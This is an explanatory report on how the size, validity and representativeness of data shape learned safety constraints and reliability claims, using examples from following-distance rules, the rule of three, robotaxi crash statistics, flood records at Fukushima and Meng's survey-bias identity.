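# How the Size, Validity and Distribution of Training Data Affect Safety-Relevant Models and Learned Safety Constraints

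## Data, models and safety constraints

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet to avoid harm, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, a maximum temperature in a reactor or a top speed for a delivery robot. Some constraints follow from physics or law. Many others come from models fitted to measurements, such as how hard cars brake or how high a river rises. Faults in the data can make these constraints over-permissive (allowing something unsafe) or over-cautious (forbidding something safe). The four kinds of fault are too few examples, an unrepresentative sample, measurements of the wrong thing, and a difference between the data and the conditions of use.

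In this report, a safety-relevant model is a model that is fitted to data and whose errors can contribute to harm. A learned constraint is a safety constraint whose form or numerical values are estimated from data.

### From loss to constraint

Safety engineers derive constraints by working backwards from harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. They then identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For example, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the town. The release is the hazard because the designers can control it, unlike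 the wind.

Analysts then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". They can add another constraint in case the first is violated. If two aircraft come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding.

The handbook warns against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is one cause of a hazard and an analyst who lists it too early may overlook other causes. One of these is a wrong number in a safety rule, which can make the system unsafe even when every component works as specified.

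A model is never safe or unsafe by itself. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it bursts at higher pressure and more violently. A relief valve improves safety more, even with thinner walls. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because it makes errors rarer but leaves their consequences just as severe.

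Analysts now apply STPA well outside aviation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI coding agents inside a generic frontier AI company. One hazard they identified is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed both at all times. They note that other analysts would plausibly arrive at a different set of hazards. The number of hazards can also vary widely between analyses. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a modified STPA, with a language model's help, to analyze a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They collected 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50, while the STPA handbook suggests seven to ten.

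Inversion produces a sentence that usually contains a quantity nobody has yet measured. For example, "minimum separation" needs a figure in miles, and "actual capabilities" needs test results.

### How data enter a constraint

Data can supply the numbers in a rule, the trigger that brings a rule into force, or the whole rule.

Numbers are the commonest case, and a car following another car makes a good example. The loss is an injury in a rear-end crash, the hazard is driving too close to stop in time, and the constraint is a minimum following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived such a distance at the company Mobileye. They supposed that the leader brakes hard without warning, that the follower takes a moment to react, and that both then brake to a standstill. If the two cars start at the same speed and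 the follower does not accelerate while reacting, their formula reduces to:

distance = v×r + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here v is the speed, r the reaction time, b the follower's braking deceleration and B the leader's. The follower travels v×r before its brakes act and v²/(2b) while braking to a stop. The formula subtracts the leader's stopping distance, v²/(2B), because the leader keeps moving while it stops. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the total is 30 + 75 − 75, or 30 m.

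Physics determines the form of this rule but not the value of B, because a follower cannot inspect the leader's brakes. An engineer with no data could treat B as infinite, as if the leader might stop dead, and keep a distance of 105 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this extreme case but rejected it because traffic could not flow, and they wanted regulators to settle on reasonable values. Knowledge of real braking reduces the distance from 105 m to 30 m, but the entire reduction depends on that knowledge being correct.

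*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the values set by UN Regulation No. 157: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, braking of up to 6 m/s² for the follower and 7 m/s² for the other vehicle, and a 2 m gap at standstill. With these values, the simplified formula gives a following distance of about 33 m at 30 m/s, before adding the 2 m gap.

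Estimates from recordings can differ greatly from these. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed an IEEE standard under which designers set bounds on the foreseeable behavior of other road users. They derived their bounds from drone footage of a university campus in Aachen with a 50 km/h limit. The hardest braking by a car in front was 2.01 m/s², across 328 cases. They found only three cases of a pedestrian walking ahead of the car and warned that this bound might not be representative.

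The same warning applies to the figure for cars. Weekday campus traffic includes ordinary slowing down but may include no emergency stops. At 50 km/h, with the reaction time and follower's braking of the example, the follower needs a gap of about 1.5 m if the leader brakes at 2.01 m/s², but about 14 m if the leader brakes at 6 m/s². The 1.5 m comes from a corrected formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that the original can fail when the follower has the better brakes, because the cars may collide partway through braking even though their calculated stopping points are in the right order.

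*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the motion of nearby vehicles, infers the braking and acceleration limits in the same family of rules from road users' past movements instead of fixing them in advance. This is partly to make the rules less conservative. A weakness of this approach is that a calm driver's recent movements don't show how hard that driver would brake for a child.

Even a precisely defined constraint can also depend on a model to enforce it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning identifies the road, and a computer-vision model checks for darkness, fog and rain. If the model fails to detect fog, the car keeps driving itself in prohibited conditions.

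Finally, an algorithm can infer the entire rule from examples of behaviour. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) gave an algorithm recordings of motorway traffic and an assumed goal for the drivers, and had it search for a constraint that would explain their driving. The researchers had to assume the goal because behaviour alone rarely shows whether a driver is obeying a limit or following a preference. Their method infers soft constraints, which hold on average over many journeys but not necessarily on each one.

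The form of the rule matters as much as its numbers. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a test suite for such algorithms that uses recordings from German motorways. One task sets a minimum distance of 20 m at every speed, and a separate task sets a speed limit of 40 m/s. At 40 m/s a car covers 20 m in half a second, which is less than the reaction time in the example above.

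### Training, testing and use

Developers fit a model to training data and estimate its error on test data, which they hold back from training. According to the National Academies, a learned component's training examples take the place of a written specification, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A test set taken from the same recordings as the training set has the same gaps, so a good score on it is no evidence of how the model handles the missing cases.

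The operating distribution is the set of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers specify that it will work. The two can differ. A domain of "motorways, dry or wet" covers both surfaces equally, but a car sold in Bergen will often drive on wet roads, and a training set recorded in Arizona will contain very few examples of them.

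### Why average error is a poor guide to hazard

Most learning algorithms look for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of examples, h is the model, each x is an input, each y is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for the difference between the model's output and that answer. Suppose that one stop in a thousand is an emergency stop. A model that always predicts gentle braking is right 99.9 per cent of the time but wrong in every emergency. The National Academies describe a milder form of this tendency, in which statistical learning often reaches a low overall error by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. The usual penalties also don't depend on the direction of the error. Squared error gives the same penalty to a following distance 5 m too long, which wastes road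 space, as to one 5 m too short, which can kill.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, builds the problem into a definition. Safety, on this account, is the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events, where an event counts as harmful only if its cost passes some threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remove. Minimising average loss deals with risk alone, and Varshney gives four reasons why that falls short:

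- The training examples may come from a different distribution than the one in use, and nobody may be able to find out which.
- Even a faithful sample leaves rare regions empty. There the model's output depends on the built-in preferences of the learning method and not on evidence.
- Averages protect people only over many uses. A diagnostic model that a hospital applies to a handful of patients can do much worse on them than its long-run error suggests.
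- The penalty L is an abstract number, whereas human cost varies from case to case.

Some decision theorists reply that probability can express all uncertainty, including ignorance. An engineer could put a probability distribution over the hardest braking on the road, but its upper end would depend on either recordings that lack hard braking or the engineer's judgement. The distinction between ignorance and other uncertainty is therefore still useful for setting a limit.

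### Random and systematic error

Averaging measurements reduces random error, which scatters them around the true value, but not systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, measured both kinds of error. They filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter, computed how far vehicles had travelled, and compared 60 of these distances with values checked by hand. Along the road, the mean error was 0.276 m and the standard deviation was 1.075 m. Averaging a hundred such measurements would reduce the random error to about 0.11 m but would not change the 0.276 m offset. With only 60 comparisons, that offset is uncertain by about 0.14 m, so some of it may be chance. Calculating the gap between two cars by subtraction cancels any offset common to both but increases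 the random error to about 1.5 m.

Random error does not always average out in a safety limit. If engineers set B to the hardest braking on record, they tend to pick a reading that noise has pushed upwards, and the maximum tends to rise as they collect more noisy readings. The noise therefore biases the limit towards caution.

### One rule, four faults

Each of the four faults moves the 30 m rule in its own way.

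The hardest braking in twenty recorded stops cannot exceed the hardest on the road, apart from measurement noise, so any error from the small sample makes the rule too permissive. If the hardest braking in the sample is 6 m/s² and some lead cars brake at 7 m/s², the rule gives a distance of 30 m when the cars need 40.7 m. More recordings of the same traffic would eventually correct this error.

Suppose the data cover a million stops but include no lead cars that brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance behind such a car is 48.75 m, but the rule still gives 30 m. Representativeness is how closely a dataset's make-up matches the operating distribution, and coverage is whether it holds enough cases of every situation that matters for safety, however rare. A perfectly representative dataset can still lack coverage if emergency stops are so rare in operation that it contains only two.

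Data are valid if they measure what the constraint is about. If a logger labels the follower's own braking as the leader's, every estimate of B equals b. The last two terms of the formula then cancel, and the rule gives 30 m however hard leaders actually brake. Collecting more data from that logger would not reveal the mistake.

Distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the operating distribution, can make a rule wrong even if it was right when engineers wrote it. If the follower can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road and the leader can still brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 67.5 m. If both can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 30 m again, so the danger comes more from the difference between the cars than from the rain. Koopman and colleagues list ways such a difference arises, including worn brakes, puddle water on a brake rotor, and a leader on cleared tarmac while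 the follower's tyres are on ice. In their worked table for two cars at 25 m/s, the required distance ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m depending on the two braking values. They propose splitting the operational design domain into small pieces, each with its own bound. The car must then detect which piece it is in, so even a rule with well-founded numbers depends on a model's prediction.

Real datasets usually have more than one fault. When Zhang and colleagues compared their Phoenix footage with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of driving clips, they found that the Waymo data underrepresent short gaps and abrupt braking. The Waymo clips date from before 2021, so the taxis' software may have changed since, and they come from several cities, so the traffic may differ. Waymo's processing also smooths each vehicle's track using both earlier and later frames, which suppresses sudden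 braking. The Phoenix footage is itself a small sample, with 38 episodes of a car slowing to a stop behind another, compared with 775 from the Waymo data. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the discrepancy to any single cause. An engineer who wanted to derive a braking limit from the Waymo clips would need to know the cause, because newer recordings would correct for outdated driving but would still underrepresent abrupt braking if their tracks were smoothed the same way.

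## Sample size and rare failures

### The rule of three

Suppose an emergency brake works in all of its first 1,000 tests. Nobody would conclude that it never fails, but the tests do rule out some failure rates. If the brake fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the largest p still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

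(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore put the bound at 3 failures in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 per cent of such test series would have contained a failure. The true rate may be far lower than the bound. If one test fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the tester needs 58 per cent more tests to support the same claim.

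For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. Supporting that figure takes 3×10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one machine, or 3.4 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. They also list the rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) allows at each of its four safety integrity levels, and the rule of three converts these into amounts of testing:

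| Safety integrity level | Allowed failures per hour | Clean running needed | Allowed failures per use | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 10⁻² | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

The hourly limits apply to equipment that runs constantly, and the per-use limits apply to equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system. Testing a system in thirty thousand simulated emergencies is realistic, but testing it for thirty-four thousand years is not.

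Tests can easily fail to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an hour of video may amount to only a few hundred separate tests of a pedestrian detector. The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and adding more tests of unrepresentative situations does not make them do so.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

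In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years with a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines. They noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested.

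One way around this might be to extrapolate from how the software improves as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required rate. By this estimate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues for eleven orders of magnitude past the last data point, which nothing in the experiment supports.

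One exception is a system that receives only one input a day in service. If testers can feed it ten inputs a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough. A flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that rate would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same limit by a Bayesian route, which combines an observer's prior belief with the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

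t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of surviving another thousand, so even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ failure-free hours. An observer with a strong prior belief can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that belief. To claim a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

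Such a belief could come from a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. Adding this record to a long clean test raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

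Relaxing the target is also a problem, because even a strict target can leave an appreciable risk. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's standard highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability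 that way. These positions mostly concern different entries in the table above, since testing can support a claim of one failure in 3,000 uses but not a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour.

### Robotaxi miles

Road traffic is a more hopeful case because human drivers crash often enough to provide a measurable benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers, whose rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

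That fleet size is now out of date. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car.

Comparisons with human drivers have grown as autonomous vehicles have driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88 per cent fewer property-damage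 claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless crashes up to the end of 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower. Waymo supplied its own mileage, since no rule requires operators to publish it, and the decision about which crashes to keep was subjective.

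A percentage doesn't show how many events it is based on. The expected numbers below are how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Source and miles | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 203 | 64 |
| Crash with a pedestrian | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 4.2 | 1 |
| Crash with a cyclist | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 2.5 | 3 |
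| Fatal crash | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 1.1 | 0 |
| Crash with any injury | Waymo, 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | Waymo, 271.3 million | 58 | 3 |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | Waymo, 271.3 million | 13 | 9 |

The evidence on injuries is strong, because three serious crashes instead of 58 cannot plausibly be luck. The small count still leaves the size of the reduction uncertain. A 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Nine head-on crashes instead of 13 could easily be chance. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues could not rule out rates from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate.

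More human data would barely narrow these ranges. Waymo's own analysis of airbag crashes indicates that once the human benchmark exceeds about 100 million miles, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the robotaxis' smaller count. The choice of benchmark can matter more. Waymo's latest figures for crashes that injured cyclists are 9 observed against 65 expected, but at the human rate in the IIHS study, the same distance would produce only about 14, and 9 is not clearly fewer than that. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments may well be right for dense streets full of bicycles, but the result for cyclists depends on them in a way that the overall result does not.

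Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the Los Angeles mileage and about 1.9 over the Atlanta mileage. With so few expected in Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. With 1.1 fatal crashes expected in the IIHS comparison, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo still publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet would need to have zero or one for the difference to be statistically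 significant, and a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have that few only about one time in five.

The discussion so far concerns whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The limit of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour is much stricter. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 11 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that the cars meet the limit would take nearly 28 times as many hours without a failure.

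The total also includes miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and safety researchers have long done the same with other car technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

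### Why the largest value on record is too small

A crash rate estimated from a small sample can be too high or too low, because a fleet can be lucky or unlucky. Apart from measurement noise, a limit set at the largest recorded value, like the braking limit, can err only by being too permissive.

The size of that error is easy to calculate if past and future observations come from the same process. Each of n + 1 observations is then equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all n before it. If engineers take the hardest braking in twenty recorded stops as their limit, about one stop in 21 will be harder. With the 328 cases in the Aachen drone footage, this falls to one in 329, but a car that follows others through five stops a day would still meet a harder stop about every two months. Engineers use similar reasoning to work out how many samples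 they need to learn constraints for an optimiser or barrier functions, which mark the edge of a safe region.

Over longer periods, the chance that a record from n years is broken in the next m years is m/(n + m). This is the Littlewood and Strigini formula, with a broken record in place of a failure. If a sea wall is built as high as the worst flood in 30 years and stands for 60, there is a two-in-three chance that a flood will exceed its height in that time.

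Engineers therefore usually design for a return period instead of the observed maximum. The 100-year flood is the level that the water has a 1 per cent chance of reaching in any given year. The probability that a 30-year record contains no flood that high is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, and for a 100-year record it is still 37 per cent. A structure that stands for 60 years has a 45 per cent chance of being exposed to at least one.

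To estimate a level that the record probably lacks, hydrologists take the highest reading of each year, fit a curve to these and extend it. The standard curve is the generalised extreme value distribution. It gives the level with a 1-in-T chance in any year as:

level = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

Here μ sets the typical yearly maximum, σ its spread, and ξ the shape of the tail. A negative ξ means that the levels have a ceiling, and a positive ξ means that very high levels stay comparatively likely. With μ = 3 m and σ = 0.5 m, the 30-year levels for ξ of −0.2, 0 (using the formula's limiting value) and 0.2 are fairly close together, at 4.2, 4.7 and 5.4 m, but the 1,000-year levels are 4.9, 6.5 and 10.5 m. Thirty yearly readings determine ξ only to within about 0.25 either way, so an estimate of zero rules out neither −0.2 nor 0.2. The engineer would have almost no evidence for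 choosing between a 5 m wall and a 10 m wall.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan used a short record to assess the tsunami risk. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the original evaluation relied mainly on historical earthquake records and evidence of recent tsunamis, and gave too little weight to geology. The designers planned for a tsunami height of 3.1 m, the highest water level on record at Onahama, a port farther south. A tsunami from Chile had reached Onahama in 1960, six years before the plant received its permit.

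The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), built reactors 1 to 4 on ground 10 m above the sea. A reassessment in 2002 increased the expected tsunami height to 5.7 m, and TEPCO raised some of its pumps. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 m flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

Evidence of larger tsunamis did exist. The Jogan tsunami of the year 869 had left sand kilometres inland on the Sendai plain, north of the plant. By 2001 geologists had dated this layer and older ones beneath it, and estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years. At that rate, a 30-year record would have about a 97 per cent chance of containing no such tsunami, and a 300-year record about a 74 per cent chance.

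Estimating the wave height at Fukushima from sand near Sendai required modelling the earthquake and the sea. TEPCO modelled both in 2008, in a trial calculation based on a government body's earthquake scenario, and got a height of up to 15.7 m. The IAEA found that further evaluations were still under way in 2011 and that the company had added no protection in the meantime.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, according to the IAEA, although earthquakes of that size had struck similar geological zones elsewhere in recent decades. The designers could have had a much larger sample if they had used sediments to look further back in time or had included comparable coasts around the world.

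### Prior knowledge, simulation and pretraining

Fukushima supports an objection to everything above. The rule of three leaves out the many things engineers know about a system's internals and surroundings. Physics, geology, simulators and models pretrained on broad data might substitute for missing observations.

Prior knowledge can make up for a shortage of observed failures. Physics gave the braking rule its form without any crashes, and sediments extended the tsunami record by thousands of years. But doubt about that knowledge limits the benefit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim about a system's dependability without being certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case,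 the remaining 1 per cent covers a system that always fails, and the overall chance of failure on each use is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that chance comes from the expert's doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce it.

Simulation can supply situations that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but not about new kinds that the software might cause.

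A simulator can also estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test drives of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, which crashed at a rate of 4.16×10⁻³ per mile, more than 2,000 times the human rate. The software received the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the tests could not reveal perception errors. Confirming a very low crash rate is harder than finding one this high, because the simulator has to contain rare situations in roughly the right proportions, and those proportions have to come from the records that lack such situations. A model trained on simulated data may also learn quirks of the simulator, a risk described in EEJournal's *When Lives Depend on Your Machine-Learned Model*.

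Pretraining can reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a behaviour, but not the number needed to verify how often it fails. A vision model that has already learned from millions of varied images may need only a handful of pictures of overturned lorries to recognise the next one. Bounding its failure rate at 3/n still takes n trials without a failure, however the developer built it. A pretrained model may be safer, and would then be more likely to get through a given test without failing.

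A harder difficulty is that rare events may come in too many types to fix one by one. Philip Koopman made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Suppose two fleets have the same crash rate, and each meets a dangerous surprise about once every million miles. If the first fleet faces ten equally common types of surprise, 100 million miles will show the developers each type about ten times, and they can fix them all. If the second faces 100,000 equally common types, the same distance will produce about 100 surprises, nearly all of them different, and fixing every one will remove only about 0.1 per cent of the danger.

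A standard way for developers to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is to take the share of surprises so far whose type has appeared only once. If almost every surprise is the first of its kind, test driving and fixing the failures found will do little to prevent more. Ordinary software can also have many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

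Koopman's argument is strongest against a process that repairs one type of failure at a time. A system that can handle new situations does not need a repair for every type, and Waymo's low injury rates across five different metropolitan areas suggest that its software generalises to some extent. It is unclear how far it generalises, because a type of failure can persist even after the developers know about it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing it. A growing fleet and closer attention might explain some of these later incidents. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so incidents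 like these do not show up in the crash rates.

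## Representativeness: what the data leave out

Adding data makes an estimate more precise but does not correct selection bias, which arises when the method of collection favours some cases over others. If a company tests its cars mostly in sunshine, it will underestimate how often they skid, and another year of the same testing will not correct the estimate. The margin of error will still shrink as cases are added, because the usual formula does not account for how they were collected, so the company will become more confident in a wrong figure.

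### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact expression for this error. The population has N cases, such as every stop that every car makes in a year. Each case has a value G, for example 1 for a hard stop and 0 for a gentle one, and a marker R, which is 1 if the case is in the dataset and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the fraction of the population in the dataset.

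The average of the recorded values equals the population average of R×G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives

error = [average(R×G) − f × average(G)] / f

The top line is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. It equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1, and σ stands for the standard deviation of G. The error is therefore

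error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Suppose that 50 of 100 stops are hard, and a logger records four hard stops and six gentle ones. The share of hard stops in the log is 40 per cent, 10 points too low. Here f is 0.1, so the square root is 3, σ is 0.5, and ρ is −0.067. The identity holds however the stops were selected, provided the recorded values are correct.

Meng also worked out how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A random sample of n cases has a mean squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size:

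effective n ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, polls in the last few weeks before the election reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Meng compared a large election survey with the actual results and found a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters. With that ρ and an f of 0.01, the formula gives the 2.3 million responses an effective sample size of about 400.

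A correlation that small arises if 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answer a poll and 1.05 per cent of everyone else does. If the electorate were evenly divided, the polls would put Trump at 47.5 per cent with a nominal margin of error of 0.06 points, compared with 5 points for a poll of 400 people. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

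Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero. Chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√N. For 231 million eligible voters, that is 0.000066, or 76 times smaller than the figure for Trump voters. More polls of the same kind would not have closed this gap. If twice as many people had answered and Trump's supporters had been just as reluctant, the estimate would still have been 47.5 per cent, because ρ would have risen along with f. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for such data, describes data quality, which ρ measures, as the only one of the three factors an analyst can control.

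Size helps once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a 1 per cent random survey with a 60 per cent response rate to an administrative register that covers 80 per cent of the population. The register is more accurate unless its ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the value being measured, is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the register covers only half the population, this threshold falls to about 13 times.

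Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because every case in it has R = 1. Finding ρ takes a separate measurement of the truth, which engineers often don't have. Pollsters get one on election day, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses the 2024 US result to calculate ρ for a poll in each state.

### The vaccine surveys

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted COVID-19 vaccine doses in the United States, which gave researchers a benchmark for survey estimates. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had had a first dose.

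| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

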